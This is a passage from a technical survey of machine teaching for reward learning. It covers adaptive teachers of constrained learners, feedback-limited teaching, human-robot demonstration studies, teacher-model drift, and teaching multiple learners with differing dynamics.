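Theorem 2 of Tschiatschek and colleagues guarantees that when ADAWARE-VOL stops, the learner's reward is at most $\epsilon$ below the best it could earn within its constraints. The teacher's estimate of the learner's feasible set always contains the true set $\Omega^L$, so the demonstrated policy earns at least as much as the learner's best feasible policy. When the algorithm stops, the learner's feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the demonstration's, so with reward weights of length at most 1, the learner earns at most $\epsilon$ less than the demonstrated policy. The theorem assumes that the teacher and learner observe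 exact feature expectations and that the learner chooses the feasible point nearest to the demonstration.

If $m$ linear inequalities define $\Omega^L$ and there are $d$ reward features, the theorem limits the number of rounds to $O(m^d)$, which can be large. The proof counts the faces of $\Omega^L$, including its edges and corners, and argues that each round eliminates one. A sharp corner can survive a cut, but the learner can land on the same face at most $2d$ times without matching the demonstration, so the growth rate for a fixed number of features doesn't change. With ten inequalities, $m^d$ is 1,000 for three features and ten billion for ten. The theorem doesn't rule out these worst cases.

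In their experiments, Tschiatschek and colleagues moved each cut a tenth of the way from the learner's response towards the demonstration, to protect against noise. In the example, the first cut becomes $x \leq 0.19$ instead of $x \leq 0.1$. The next demonstration is (0.19, 0.81), from which the learner earns 0.829. Its shortfall from 0.91 shrinks tenfold in each later round, so it earns 0.902 and then 0.909. Because the teacher approaches the constraint gradually, the argument about counting faces no longer applies.

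### ADAWARE-LIN

ADAWARE-LIN builds no estimate of the learner's constraints. It takes the learner's last result and aims a little further in the direction of the true reward:

$$\mu^T_{i+1} = \mu^L_i + \alpha_i\,\mathbf{w}^*.$$

Some policy in the environment must be able to achieve the target, even if this learner cannot. The teacher uses binary search to find the largest suitable $\alpha_i$ between two fixed limits, $\alpha_{\min}$ and $\alpha_{\max}$. For each candidate, it solves an IRL problem to check whether some policy matches the target. Narrowing the range to a thousandth of its original width takes about ten such problems.

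The learner's reward rises whenever it moves. It moves only to get closer to the target, which lies in the direction of $\mathbf{w}^*$ from its last result, so any point closer to the target than that result also earns more. The learner stays where it is only if nothing in its feasible set earns more.

In the two-object example, the learner's first response is (0.1, 0) and $\mathbf{w}^*$ is (1, 0.9). The teacher can go as far as $\alpha = 0.47$, where the shares of time add up to 1. With the largest feasible step in every round, the teaching proceeds like this:

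| Round | Demonstration | What the learner does | Reward of the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| 2 | (0.574, 0.426) | (0.1, 0.426) | 0.484 |
| 3 | (0.349, 0.651) | (0.1, 0.651) | 0.686 |
| 4 | (0.231, 0.769) | (0.1, 0.769) | 0.792 |

Each round removes 47% of the remaining gap between the reward and 0.91, so the reward approaches 0.91 without reaching it. ADAWARE-VOL reached 0.91 in its second round because a single cut happened to reveal the whole constraint.

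Theorem 3 covers the general case. Let $\bar R_L$ be the most the learner can earn within its constraints, and let $D$ be the diameter of the set of feature expectations that the environment allows. Suppose that as long as the learner is more than $\varepsilon$ below $\bar R_L$, the teacher can always take a step of at least $\alpha_{\min}$. Then the learner's reward rises in every round, and it comes within $2\varepsilon$ of $\bar R_L$ after at most

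$$O\Big(\frac{D^2}{\varepsilon\,\alpha_{\min}}\log\frac{D}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

rounds. Unlike the limit for ADAWARE-VOL, this one does not grow exponentially with the number of features.

The proof uses the learner's latest gain $\Delta R_i$ to limit how much it could still gain. With weights of length 1,

$$\bar R_L - R(\mu^L_i) \leq \Delta R_i + D\sqrt{\frac{\Delta R_i}{\alpha_i-\Delta R_i}}.$$

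If a long step produces almost no gain, the learner must be close to its best. In the example, however, the steps and gains shrink in proportion, so the expression under the root stays the same and the inequality never becomes informative. The guarantee is therefore loose. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the steps get as short as 0.006 and the expression inside $O(\cdot)$ exceeds 100,000, but the learner gets within 0.02 of its best after six more demonstrations.

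The assumption about $\alpha_{\min}$ also affects the end of teaching. When the teacher can no longer take a step as long as $\alpha_{\min}$, it demonstrates the achievable policy nearest to the target. In the example with $\alpha_{\min} = 0.1$, these last demonstrations contain slightly too few pluses, and the learner settles at 0.901.

### Tests on the object worlds

Tschiatschek and colleagues tested both methods on the grids with stars, pluses and dots. The learner was L2, with the same hard limits as in the tests of AWARE-CMDP. They added a conservative teacher, CONSERV, which assumes that the learner has all six of the preferences that L5 has. The table from Tschiatschek and colleagues shows the learner's average reward over 10 random grids of each size:

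| Teacher | 10 by 10 | 15 by 15 | 20 by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWARE-CMDP (knows the constraints) | 7.62 | 7.44 | 7.19 |
| Learner-agnostic | 3.94 | 3.84 | 3.95 |
| CONSERV | 1.68 | 1.67 | 1.62 |
| ADAWARE-VOL, round 3 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.29 |
| ADAWARE-VOL, end | 6.85 | 7.06 | 6.77 |
| ADAWARE-LIN, round 3 | 6.14 | 6.28 | 6.37 |
| ADAWARE-LIN, end | 7.64 | 7.53 | 7.29 |

Guessing too many constraints was worse than ignoring them. The learner taught by CONSERV earned about as much reward as it would from collecting only dots, which was less than half of what it earned when taught with the optimal demonstration.

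Both adaptive teachers came close to AWARE-CMDP. ADAWARE-VOL was faster, as in the two-object example, but then lost some of its gains, while ADAWARE-LIN kept improving. Tschiatschek and colleagues attribute the decline to the simulated learner, which only approximated the nearest feasible point. It was a maximum causal entropy learner with hard limits on its preferences and a heavy penalty for mismatch. Such a learner still acts somewhat randomly, so it can fall short of a demonstration even when those limits allow it to match.

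ADAWARE-VOL treats every shortfall as a constraint. Suppose the learner in the two-object example always collects 0.05 fewer pluses than it could. The teacher demonstrates (0.1, 0.9), the learner responds with (0.1, 0.85), and the teacher concludes that the learner cannot do more. The teacher then demonstrates (0.1, 0.85), and the learner responds with (0.1, 0.80). The learner's reward falls from 0.865 to 0.82 and keeps falling. Moving the cut a tenth of the way towards the demonstration slows the decline only slightly, because the safety margin shrinks with the mismatch. ADAWARE-LIN restarts from the learner's latest result, so the same learner's reward would level off at about 0.81.

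The learner's inexact matching probably also explains why the adaptive teachers slightly beat AWARE-CMDP on the two larger grids. AWARE-CMDP's demonstration is the best one for a learner that matches it exactly, but if the learner tends to fall short of the demonstration, a teacher can do better by demonstrating somewhat more than the constraints allow.

A reviewer asked Tschiatschek and colleagues how the adaptive methods would perform with more preference features than L2's two. The appendix adds L1, with none, and L3, with four, but not L4 or L5. All the grids had only three reward features, so the experiments do not test the exponential growth in Theorem 2.

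### Teaching from one trajectory per round

Both methods need the learner's feature expectations after every demonstration. If the learner or its environment involves chance, the teacher has to watch many trajectories to estimate them. Earlier interactive teachers, by Kamalaruban and colleagues and by Yengera and colleagues, also rely on a lot of feedback. Zayanov and colleagues describe these teachers as able to periodically watch many of the learner's trajectories from every initial state.

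Zayanov and colleagues allow only one trajectory per round, from an initial state that the teacher picks. The teacher does not know how the learner turns demonstrations into a reward, or a reward into a policy. But the learner has the same features as the teacher, can represent the true reward and has no preference constraints. The teacher tries to find out the learner's current estimate of the reward rather than its constraints.

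Their algorithm, Teaching with Limited Feedback (TLimF), has three parts, which it runs in every round.

1. **Choosing where to look.** The teacher samples many possible reward weights and rates each by how well it explains the learner's past trajectories. For each initial state, it then asks how wrong its current estimate of the learner's policy could be there, and picks the state with the largest plausible error. Technically this is the *value at risk*, here the 95th percentile of the error.
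2. **Estimating the learner's policy.** The learner produces a trajectory $\xi^L$ from the chosen state $s_0$. The teacher adjusts its estimate $\hat\theta$ of the learner's weights by repeating the step $\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \eta\,\big(\mu(\xi^L)-\mu(\hat\pi^L,s_0)\big)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $\hat\pi^L$ is the softmax policy for the current $\hat\theta$, and $\mu(\hat\pi^L,s_0)$ holds its feature expectations from $s_0$. This is maximum causal entropy IRL, with the teacher learning from the learner.
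3. **Choosing a demonstration.** From a pool of candidates, the teacher picks the trajectory that maximises $\prod_t \pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)/\hat\pi^L(a_t\mid s_t)$, which is high for behaviour that is likely under the optimal policy but unlikely under the learner's.

Suppose the teacher can show either of two trajectories, each with ten actions that the optimal policy takes with certainty. The learner would take each action in the first with probability 0.9 and each action in the second with probability 0.5. The ratio of the optimal policy's probability of taking all ten actions to the learner's is 2.9 for the first trajectory and 1,024 for the second, so the teacher shows the second one first.

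Standard IRL assumes that all trajectories come from one fixed policy, but this learner changes after every demonstration. TLimF therefore updates its weight estimate using only the newest trajectory, starting from the previous estimate. When choosing where to observe the learner next, it raises the likelihood of each older trajectory to a power that is multiplied by 0.4 each round, so a trajectory from three rounds ago has an exponent of about 0.06.

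### Results in a driving simulation

Zayanov and colleagues tested TLimF in a simple driving world with 40 separate roads, each two lanes wide and ten cells long. There were eight types of road, including some with heavy traffic, some with stones in the right lane, and some with grass and pedestrians. Eight features determined the reward. The reward was −10 for hitting a pedestrian, −5 for hitting a car, −1 for driving over a stone, and +1 for driving in the lane for high-occupancy vehicles.

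The simulated learner started with random weights and took one gradient step after each demonstration to make the demonstrated actions more likely. It judged an action only by the features of the next cell, whereas TLimF models it as planning to the end of the road, so the teacher's model of how the learner chose its actions was somewhat wrong.

The researchers compared TLimF with four other teachers. One demonstrated optimal behaviour from random initial states. Another used TLimF's methods but picked the learner's starting states at random. A third chose starting states and estimated the policy with the original methods, which treat old and new trajectories alike. The fourth always knew the learner's exact policy. The table shows how many rounds each needed, on average over 16 runs, to bring the learner's loss below three thresholds:

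| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| TLimF with random starting states | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| Original methods | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| TLimF | 8 | 19 | 46 |
| Knows the learner's policy | 5 | 11 | 27 |

One trajectory per round was enough to halve the number of demonstrations needed to reach a loss of 0.5. Knowing the learner's policy exactly would have nearly halved that number again. Picking informative starting states helped most at the beginning, but saved only three rounds by the last threshold. Most of the advantage over random demonstrations therefore came from estimating the learner's policy and choosing demonstrations accordingly.

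The teacher with the original methods used feedback badly, and it needed more rounds to reach every threshold than random demonstrations, which used no feedback. It did well for the first six rounds, while the learner's earlier trajectories were still recent, but its performance then deteriorated.

TLimF has no convergence guarantee yet. Zayanov and colleagues also warn that it may give too much weight to the latest trajectory when trajectories are short. They suggest giving older trajectories some weight, or asking the learner for more than one per round. Older evidence may also still be valid in some places. For example, a demonstration on a road with pedestrians may not change how the learner drives on a road with stones, so the teacher may not need to discount earlier trajectories from the road with stones.

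### How the teacher can notice a failure

A teacher that observes the learner's feature expectations and knows $\mathbf{w}^*$ can calculate the learner's true reward after every round. An ADAWARE-VOL teacher would therefore have seen the reward decline during the experiments. The learner in this model responds only to the latest demonstration, so the teacher could have repeated the one that had worked best. On the 10-by-10 grids, where the algorithm ended with an average reward of 6.85, this would have kept the average at 7.50 or more. With ADAWARE-LIN, the reward stops rising both when teaching fails and when the learner has reached its best, and the teacher can distinguish the two only if its last steps were long.

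TLimF's failures are harder to detect. As Zayanov and colleagues state the algorithm, it stops when the learner's true loss falls below a threshold. The teacher cannot calculate this loss without knowing the learner's policy, so it has to rely on its own estimate of that policy, which may be the source of the failure. A simple safeguard would be to check how well the estimate predicts each new trajectory before using that trajectory for an update.

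If a learner avoids stars because of a preference constraint, a TLimF teacher will wrongly infer that it assigns them a low reward. Trajectories that collect stars will then have the highest ratio, since the optimal policy favours them and the learner doesn't, so the teacher will keep showing them. An ADAWARE teacher avoids this mistake, but it can mistake slow learning for a constraint, because it attributes every shortfall to one.

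The teacher can also get feedback by asking people questions. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), a program teaches people a robot's reward function and tests them by asking what the robot would do. In one example, the robot delivers packages, and its reward function penalizes crossing mud three times as much as taking an action. The robot would therefore cross one patch of mud rather than take a detour of four extra actions. A person who predicts the detour must believe that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for four actions. Each wrong answer gives a half-space, as in ADAWARE-VOL, but here the half-space limits what the person may believe about the reward.

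Lee and colleagues use soft cuts. The program represents the person's possible beliefs as a cloud of weighted points. An answer leaves the points on the consistent side equally plausible and makes the others less plausible the further they lie from the boundary, so a careless answer does not permanently rule anything out. If the answers conflict too strongly with the cloud, the program starts a new one. In a user study, this form of teaching reduced the regret of people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Similar cuts might help ADAWARE-VOL, whose errors in the object worlds accumulated because it could never undo a cut.

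In all these methods, the teacher must infer the learner's state from its behaviour or answers. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026), the learner instead reports what it has understood, so that it can correct the teacher when the teacher's model of it is out of date.

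## When the teacher's model of the learner is wrong or out of date

A learner-aware teacher relies on a model of the learner, which may be slightly wrong from the start or become inaccurate as the learner changes.

How much the learner loses when the teacher is wrong about its limit depends on the direction of the error. Suppose the teacher in the example with stars and pluses demonstrates the best policy for the limit it believes the learner has. If it believes that the learner accepts 30% of its time on stars and the real limit is 10%, it shows (0.3, 0.7). The learner responds with (0.1, 0.7) and earns 0.73, which is 0.18 less than it could. If the teacher believes the limit is 10% and it is really 30%, it shows (0.1, 0.9), and the learner loses only 0.02. Assuming too strict a limit is therefore safer in this example, but only because pluses are worth nearly as much as stars. If pluses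 were worth 0.2, the learner would lose 0.04 when the assumed limit was too loose and 0.16 when it was too strict. The conservative teacher in the object worlds did badly because the learner's main alternative there was to collect dots worth 0.2.

### Errors about where the learner starts and how fast it learns

Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, asked which errors a teacher can tolerate. They studied supervised learning, where the teacher shows labelled examples and the learner must find the right classification rule. The learner starts with a score $Q_0(h)$ for each hypothesis $h$ and multiplies that score by $1-\eta$ each time an example contradicts $h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The learner then picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its score. The teacher looks for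 the smallest set of examples that brings the learner's expected error down to $\epsilon$.

Errors about the starting scores do limited harm. If the teacher's estimate of every score lies between $1-\delta_1$ and $1+\delta_2$ times the true score, the learner's error is at most

$$\epsilon\,\frac{1+\delta_2}{1-\delta_1}.$$

If the teacher's estimates of the scores are off by up to 50% in either direction, the error can triple, for example from 0.001 to 0.003. The harm stays bounded because each teaching example multiplies the real score and the teacher's estimate by the same factor, so their ratio never changes.

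A teacher's errors about the learning rate compound with every example. Suppose a learner finds two hypotheses equally plausible, one always right and the other always wrong. The true rate is 0.5, but the teacher believes it is 0.6. To reach an error of 0.001, the teacher shows 8 examples, but the learner's error is still 0.004. The error is much larger for a learner that starts out favouring the wrong hypothesis by two billion to one. The teacher stops after 31 examples, and this learner is still wrong about half the time. A teacher that underestimates the rate shows more examples than necessary. If it believes the rate is 0.4, it shows the first learner 14 examples when 10 would be enough.

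Devidze and colleagues prove that for any error in the learning rate, the teacher fails on some problem of this kind. This rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't mean that a typical teacher fails so badly. In their simulations, the teacher failed mainly because it stopped at the wrong time, and less because it chose the wrong examples. A teacher can avoid stopping too early by checking the learner's actual progress.

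The teacher may also be wrong about the features the learner uses. Devidze and colleagues bound the learner's error in this case too, provided that small changes in the features alter few labels. But their bound includes the teacher's error in judging how accurate each hypothesis is, divided by the learner's starting score for the right one. With 67 equally plausible hypotheses, misjudging accuracy by one percentage point raises the bound to at least 0.67. The simulations are better evidence that such errors are tolerable. In tests with 160 images of moths and butterflies and 67 hypotheses, teaching still worked well when the researchers added noise to the features or made the starting scores wrong by up to 80%. When the learning rate was wrong, the learner's error was high or the lessons were very long, as the theory predicts.

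These theorems do not cover reward learners. In reward learning, a comparable quantity is how far one demonstration moves the learner's reward weights. The TLimF teacher does not need this value in advance, because it re-estimates the learner's policy after every demonstration.

### People who cannot tell optimal from nearly optimal

In experiments with human learners, the robot is usually the teacher. It demonstrates behaviour based on its own reward function, and a person has to predict what it will do in other situations. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, used this approach to teach people the driving style of a simulated self-driving car. The car's reward combined five features, including distance from another car, acceleration and turning.

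An exact learner rules out every reward under which the demonstrated path is not optimal. For such a learner, the teaching algorithm chose a single drive, because every other candidate reward would have led to a path that was at least slightly different. People can hardly notice such small differences, so Huang and colleagues built five models of an approximate learner. The models differed in how they measured the similarity between two drives and in whether a dissimilar drive ruled a reward out or only made it less likely.

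The study recruited 191 people and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched the drives chosen for one of the six models, then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new traffic situations. The score was the person's confidence, from 1 to 7, counted as negative if the answer was wrong.

In the best approximate model, the learner rules out a reward only if its optimal path is physically far from the demonstrated one. People taught with this model scored significantly higher than people taught with the exact one (p = 0.025), but most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. The researchers picked this model from five after seeing the scores, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The number of drives shown had almost no correlation with the scores, so it does not explain the differences between models.

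The 28 people who saw the car drive in eight randomly chosen traffic situations did not score significantly worse than those taught with the best model (p = 0.23), and they seemed to do better than those taught with the exact one. A likely reason, Huang and colleagues found, is that people who saw the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front. They did worse on merging situations than people who had seen neither kind of merge. When the researchers added drives until every strategy appeared, the best model did beat random drives (p = 0.049). Otherwise random drives that covered every strategy did not produce a significant improvement.

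Language models can also misjudge whether an example fits a hypothesis. In *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) asked a small model, GPT-5-nano, which of five primes divides a given number. When they picked numbers for which the model rarely made division mistakes, it gave a wrong answer less than 10% of the time. For other numbers, its error rate was often above 50%. Stronger models made almost no mistakes on this task.

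### Summaries for the wrong kind of learner

People may expect a robot to do what it did in a similar situation, without inferring a reward. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared summaries designed for an imitator, which copies actions from similar states, with summaries designed for a reward learner, which infers a reward and plans with it. Each summary was a small set of states with the action that a program took in each.

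The researchers then showed 147 people one summary each and asked them to predict the program's action in nine new states. Some people saw a program that chose HIV treatments from blood test results. Others saw one that moved through a grid of coloured tiles. The table shows the share of correct predictions, with simulated learners for comparison:

| Task | Summary designed for | Simulated imitator | Simulated reward learner | People |
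|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Imitator | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV treatment | Reward learner | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Grid | Imitator | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Grid | Reward learner | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Summaries made for the wrong kind of learner greatly reduced the simulated learners' accuracy, partly because the researchers chose summaries and test states that showed this effect. For people, the choice of summary mattered only in the HIV task, where the one made for imitators worked better. This matches how people said they made their predictions in that task, since 78% described some form of imitation and only one person described inferring a goal. Some of the difference may also come from layout, because one summary showed separate states and the other showed short sequences.

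In the grid, 27% of people described inferring a goal and 15% described imitation, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Those who inferred a goal predicted 66% of actions correctly, compared with 27% for the imitators, but neither group was large. Even among those who inferred a goal, the summary designed for reward learners was no better than the other one. Some people also used features that the program ignored. For example, they thought it was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told in the instructions that it responded only to tile colours. Modelling a human learner therefore takes more than choosing between two learning rules. Lage and colleagues recommend involving people in choosing the examples.

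### Demonstrations chosen for what a person currently believes

A person's expectations also affect what they learn from a demonstration. Someone who has seen the delivery robot from the earlier example take two extra steps to avoid mud may expect it to take four extra steps if necessary. If it walks through the mud instead, the demonstration contradicts that expectation and teaches the person an upper limit on the penalty for mud.

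Standard IRL teaching compares the robot's path only with paths that take one different action and then continue optimally, so it can miss the paths a person would expect given their current beliefs. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead sampled reward weights that the person might currently believe and computed the path each would predict. Their program then showed the demonstration that ruled out the most of these beliefs, updated its model of the person and repeated the process.

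A study with 216 people compared the new teaching method with the standard one in three simple games. In each game, people watched five to seven demonstrations and then predicted the robot's path in six new layouts. On easy tests, people taught with the new method gave the optimal path 83% of the time, compared with 90% for the standard method. On hard tests, the new method did better, with 44% compared with 37%. Overall performance did not differ significantly, and people found the new method more demanding.

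The loss on easy tests came from one of the two groups taught with the new method. This group saw demonstrations about all the reward features from the start and got 75% of the easy tests right. The other group learned about the features step by step and got 91% right, the same as people taught with the standard method. Introducing features gradually may let a teacher keep the gains on hard tests and avoid the losses on easy ones, although it had no significant effect overall.

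The program also modeled the person as drawing every conclusion that each demonstration supported, and it never checked whether they had. Lee and colleagues later suggested that the lessons had moved past the early concepts too quickly, so their closed-loop program tests people while it teaches them. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same kind of belief model but gives all participants one fixed curriculum, for consistency with earlier studies.

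### A learner that corrects its teacher

The learner can also help correct the teacher's model of it. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), people taught a program a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red cards in one and blue cards in the other. Many people keep sorting red and blue cards to teach such a rule, although the program may need other cards to rule out rules based on shape or number. The program estimated what the teacher thought it had learned. When this estimate differed from what it had actually learned, it displayed an *understanding statement*, which named what the teacher seemed to be teaching and an alternative that was still possible.

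This program looked for errors caused by people's biases, such as their tendency to look for confirmation. In a study with 30 people, participants chose significantly more informative cards with it than with versions that only reported their own uncertainty.

Mirenzi and Admoni apply the idea to reward learning and to another source of error, a change in the learner that the teacher did not see. Suppose one family member teaches a household robot where the cutlery goes, and another later teaches it where the mug goes. When the first returns, they may teach the mug's position again, not knowing that the robot has already learned it. Mirenzi and Admoni call a gap between the teacher's model of the learner and what the learner believes *teacher-model drift*.

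Their teacher shows pairs of arrangements and marks the better one. Each pair gives a half-space of possible reward weights, as in the comparisons described earlier. Suppose the learner has narrowed the weights down to a region $R$, while the teacher thinks that they could still be anywhere in a larger region $R^T$. The drift is

$$D = \log_2\frac{\text{size of }R^T}{\text{size of }R}.$$

A pair that halves a region removes one bit from it, and a pair that leaves a quarter of it removes two bits. If feedback contains no errors and rules weights out completely, three kinds of event change the drift:

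- A pair from another teacher adds as many bits as it removes from $R$.
- A pair from this teacher changes both regions. The drift falls if the pair removes more bits from $R^T$ than from $R$.
- An understanding statement removes bits from $R^T$ alone, so the drift falls by that many bits.

### Two bits or 0.68

With two reward features, the possible weight vectors of length 1 form a circle, so each reward corresponds to an angle. Suppose the learner knows that the angle lies between 0° and 180°. A first teacher, who knows the right answer, shows a pair that leaves only the range from 0° to 45°, which removes two bits of uncertainty. A learner that chose its own question would gain at most one bit on average, because it could not know which half of the range the answer would rule out.

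A second teacher missed this lesson and still thinks the range is 180°, so the drift is 2 bits. That teacher may well choose the same pair, expecting to remove 2 bits, and teach the learner nothing. The wasted round would update the second teacher's model, but an understanding statement can do that without using a round.

The simplest statement summarises the learner's average belief, here 22.5°. The statement is a half-space, so the teacher learns only that the angle lies within 90° of this value. The teacher's range shrinks from 180° to 112.5°, which recovers 0.68 of the 2 bits. Mirenzi and Admoni's method chooses the statement that narrows the teacher's range the most without contradicting what the learner knows. In this example, that statement rules out every angle from 45° to 180° and recovers both bits. The method requires the learner to keep its own estimate of the teacher's model.

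The advantage of such a targeted statement should grow as the teacher learns more. Stating the average belief rules out only rewards more than 90° from that average, and a teacher with a fairly accurate model has already ruled out most of those.

### Tests with four teachers and with 101 people

Mirenzi and Admoni simulated four teachers who took turns of two rounds each and saw none of the others' pairs. Rewards had between 10 and 30 features. The measure of success was *alignment*, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and the weights that the learner still considered possible. The number of rounds needed to reach an alignment of 0.8 grew in proportion to the number of features:

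| Who chose the pairs | Rounds per feature |
|---|---|
| The learner | 1.6 |
| Teachers whose models drifted | 1.1 |
| Teachers who received targeted statements | 0.95 |
| Teachers whose models were always up to date | 0.8 |

With 30 features, drift therefore added about nine rounds, and the targeted statements eliminated about half of them. Statements of the average belief helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more. Even without statements, the teachers did much better than a learner that chose its own questions. The simulated learner only made unlikely weights less plausible and never ruled them out, so the exact accounting in bits does not apply to it. The results are still in the order that the accounting predicts.

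In the study with people, 101 participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each participant took turns with a simulated co-teacher, whose lessons they could not see, and taught 8 of the 16 rounds in each block. In some blocks, the robot began each of the participant's rounds with a statement, shown as a pair of arrangements.

The robot's final alignment was higher with targeted statements than with no statements (p = 0.006) or with statements of its average belief (p = 0.018). The effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations. Final alignment also reflects the lessons of the co-teacher, whose model of the robot was always correct, so the researchers also measured how much regret the participants removed in their own rounds. On this measure, targeted statements were better than none (p = 0.038), but not significantly better than statements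 of the average belief (p = 0.476, 0.07 standard deviations).

The evidence is therefore weak that people teach better when the robot models their beliefs than when it reports its own. The method may have been at a disadvantage with people because the robot assumed that participants understood every statement perfectly and updated their beliefs as the robot would. If they did not, its estimate of their beliefs would have become less accurate.

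### When the learner is wrong about the teacher

Learners also make assumptions about their teachers, usually that a demonstration shows the best way to do the task. A learner-aware teacher may violate this assumption on purpose. This is how the learner in the earlier example could come to value stars and pluses equally.

The learner could instead assume that the teacher is adapting to it, but this can also be wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the two mistakes. A *literal* teacher just does the task well, while a *pedagogic* teacher chooses the demonstration that best conveys the reward to a learner who expects a literal teacher. Literal and pedagogic learners each assume the corresponding kind of teacher.

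In their example, a person can reach a goal over grass or along a pavement. The robot knows that the pavement is allowed but not whether the grass is. If both are allowed, a literal teacher takes either route with equal probability, whereas a pedagogic teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially gives the grass a 50% chance of being allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to one third, and a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero.

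A literal robot taught by a pedagogic teacher is only less certain than it could be. But if the teacher is literal and the grass is allowed, a pedagogic robot will half the time be certain of something false.

Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the better one. Let $U(H,R)$ be the payoff that teacher $H$ and learner $R$ share, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then

$$U(H_1,R_1)\geq U(H_1,R_0)\geq U(H_0,R_0)\geq U(H_0,R_1).$$

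The first and last inequalities hold because each learner does the best it can with the teacher it assumes. The middle one holds because the pedagogic teacher chooses demonstrations that work at least as well for a literal learner as a literal teacher's would.

This ranking applies only to the payoff the teacher tried to improve. An AWARE-CMDP teacher tries to increase what the learner earns within its limits, and by that standard the literal learner benefits, earning 0.91 instead of 0.1. The proof does not cover how accurately the learner infers the reward, and the adapted demonstration makes that inference less accurate.

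Milli and Dragan also used data from an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through grids with safe and dangerous tiles. Some people only had to score points, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that its points would count towards their bonus. As the proof predicts, a pedagogic robot watching the first group inferred the right reward less often than a literal robot watching the second group. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant.

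Part of the reason is that some people did not teach in the way the pedagogic model describes. It fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of those who were trying to teach. In simulations with this mixture of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

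Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of the teacher's behaviour did not improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan construct an example in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as another does, but gives a lower probability to the true explanations of that behaviour. A model that predicts demonstrations well can therefore be the wrong one for inferring rewards from them.

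## Teaching several different learners at once

The methods described so far adapt the teaching to one learner. Showing several learners the same demonstration could save effort, but a demonstration that helps one may mislead another. Melo and Lopes ask when one demonstration can teach a reward to learners that differ in their dynamics, discount factors or reward features. Teaching succeeds if every learner learns a reward that is policy-equivalent to the true one in that learner's own world.

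Their learner sees a set of state-action pairs and assigns a value $v(s)$ to every state. It makes these values as high as possible while keeping the reward of each state between 0 and a fixed maximum. The demonstration enters through a single constraint:

$$\sum_{s'}\big[T^L(s'\mid s,a)-T^L(s'\mid s,b)\big]\,v(s')\;\geq\;\varepsilon \quad\text{for every demonstrated } (s,a) \text{ and every other action } b.$$

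A demonstrated action must lead to next states worth at least $\varepsilon$ more, on average, than those any other action leads to. The learner takes this average using its own transition probabilities $T^L$, so two learners can draw different conclusions from the same action. Finally, the learner computes each state's reward as the state's value minus the discounted value of the best next step.

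### Two learners on one chain

Melo and Lopes illustrate the problem with five states and two actions:

| State | Reward | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Go to 2 | Go to 3 |
| 2 | 0 | Go to 4 | Go to 5 |
| 3 | 1 | Stay | Stay |
| 4 | 0 | Stay | Stay |
| 5 | 2 | Stay | Stay |

Both learners should take b in state 2. In state 1, learner A should take a, because with $\gamma = 0.9$ the route through state 2 to state 5 earns 16.2 and going to state 3 earns only 9. Learner B differs in one respect: in state 1, action a works only with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves B where it is. Waiting for it to work is worthwhile only if

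$$p > \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \approx 0.11.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.05, so that B needs 20 attempts on average. B then earns 5.6 by persisting with a and 9 by taking b. A common demonstration has to include b in state 2, since otherwise the learners have no reason to prefer state 5 to state 4. That leaves three options for state 1:

| What the teacher shows in state 1 | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
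| Action a | 16.2 | 5.6 |
| Action b | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing | 12.6 | 8.6 |
| *Best possible* | *16.2* | *9* |

If the teacher shows nothing in state 1, both learners give states 2 and 3 the highest possible value and have no preference between the two actions. The table assumes that they then choose at random each time. Every demonstration shown to both learners fails at least one of them, and the one that leaves out state 1 fails both.

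### Differences in dynamics, discounting and features

If a demonstration covers every state, learners have nothing to infer, so they all copy it. For incomplete demonstrations, Melo and Lopes prove three negative results, each with an example of two learners that see the same demonstration but end up with different policies.

The learners in one pair differ only in their dynamics. After the demonstration, both prefer the same state to another, but they need different actions to reach it.

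Another pair of learners differs only in the discount factor $\gamma$. From the demonstration, both learners conclude that one state is worth $\varepsilon$ less than the maximum and another is worth $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\varepsilon$ less. The second difference is $0.11\varepsilon$ for a learner with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $9\varepsilon$ for one with $\gamma = 0.9$, so the learners disagree about which state to head for.

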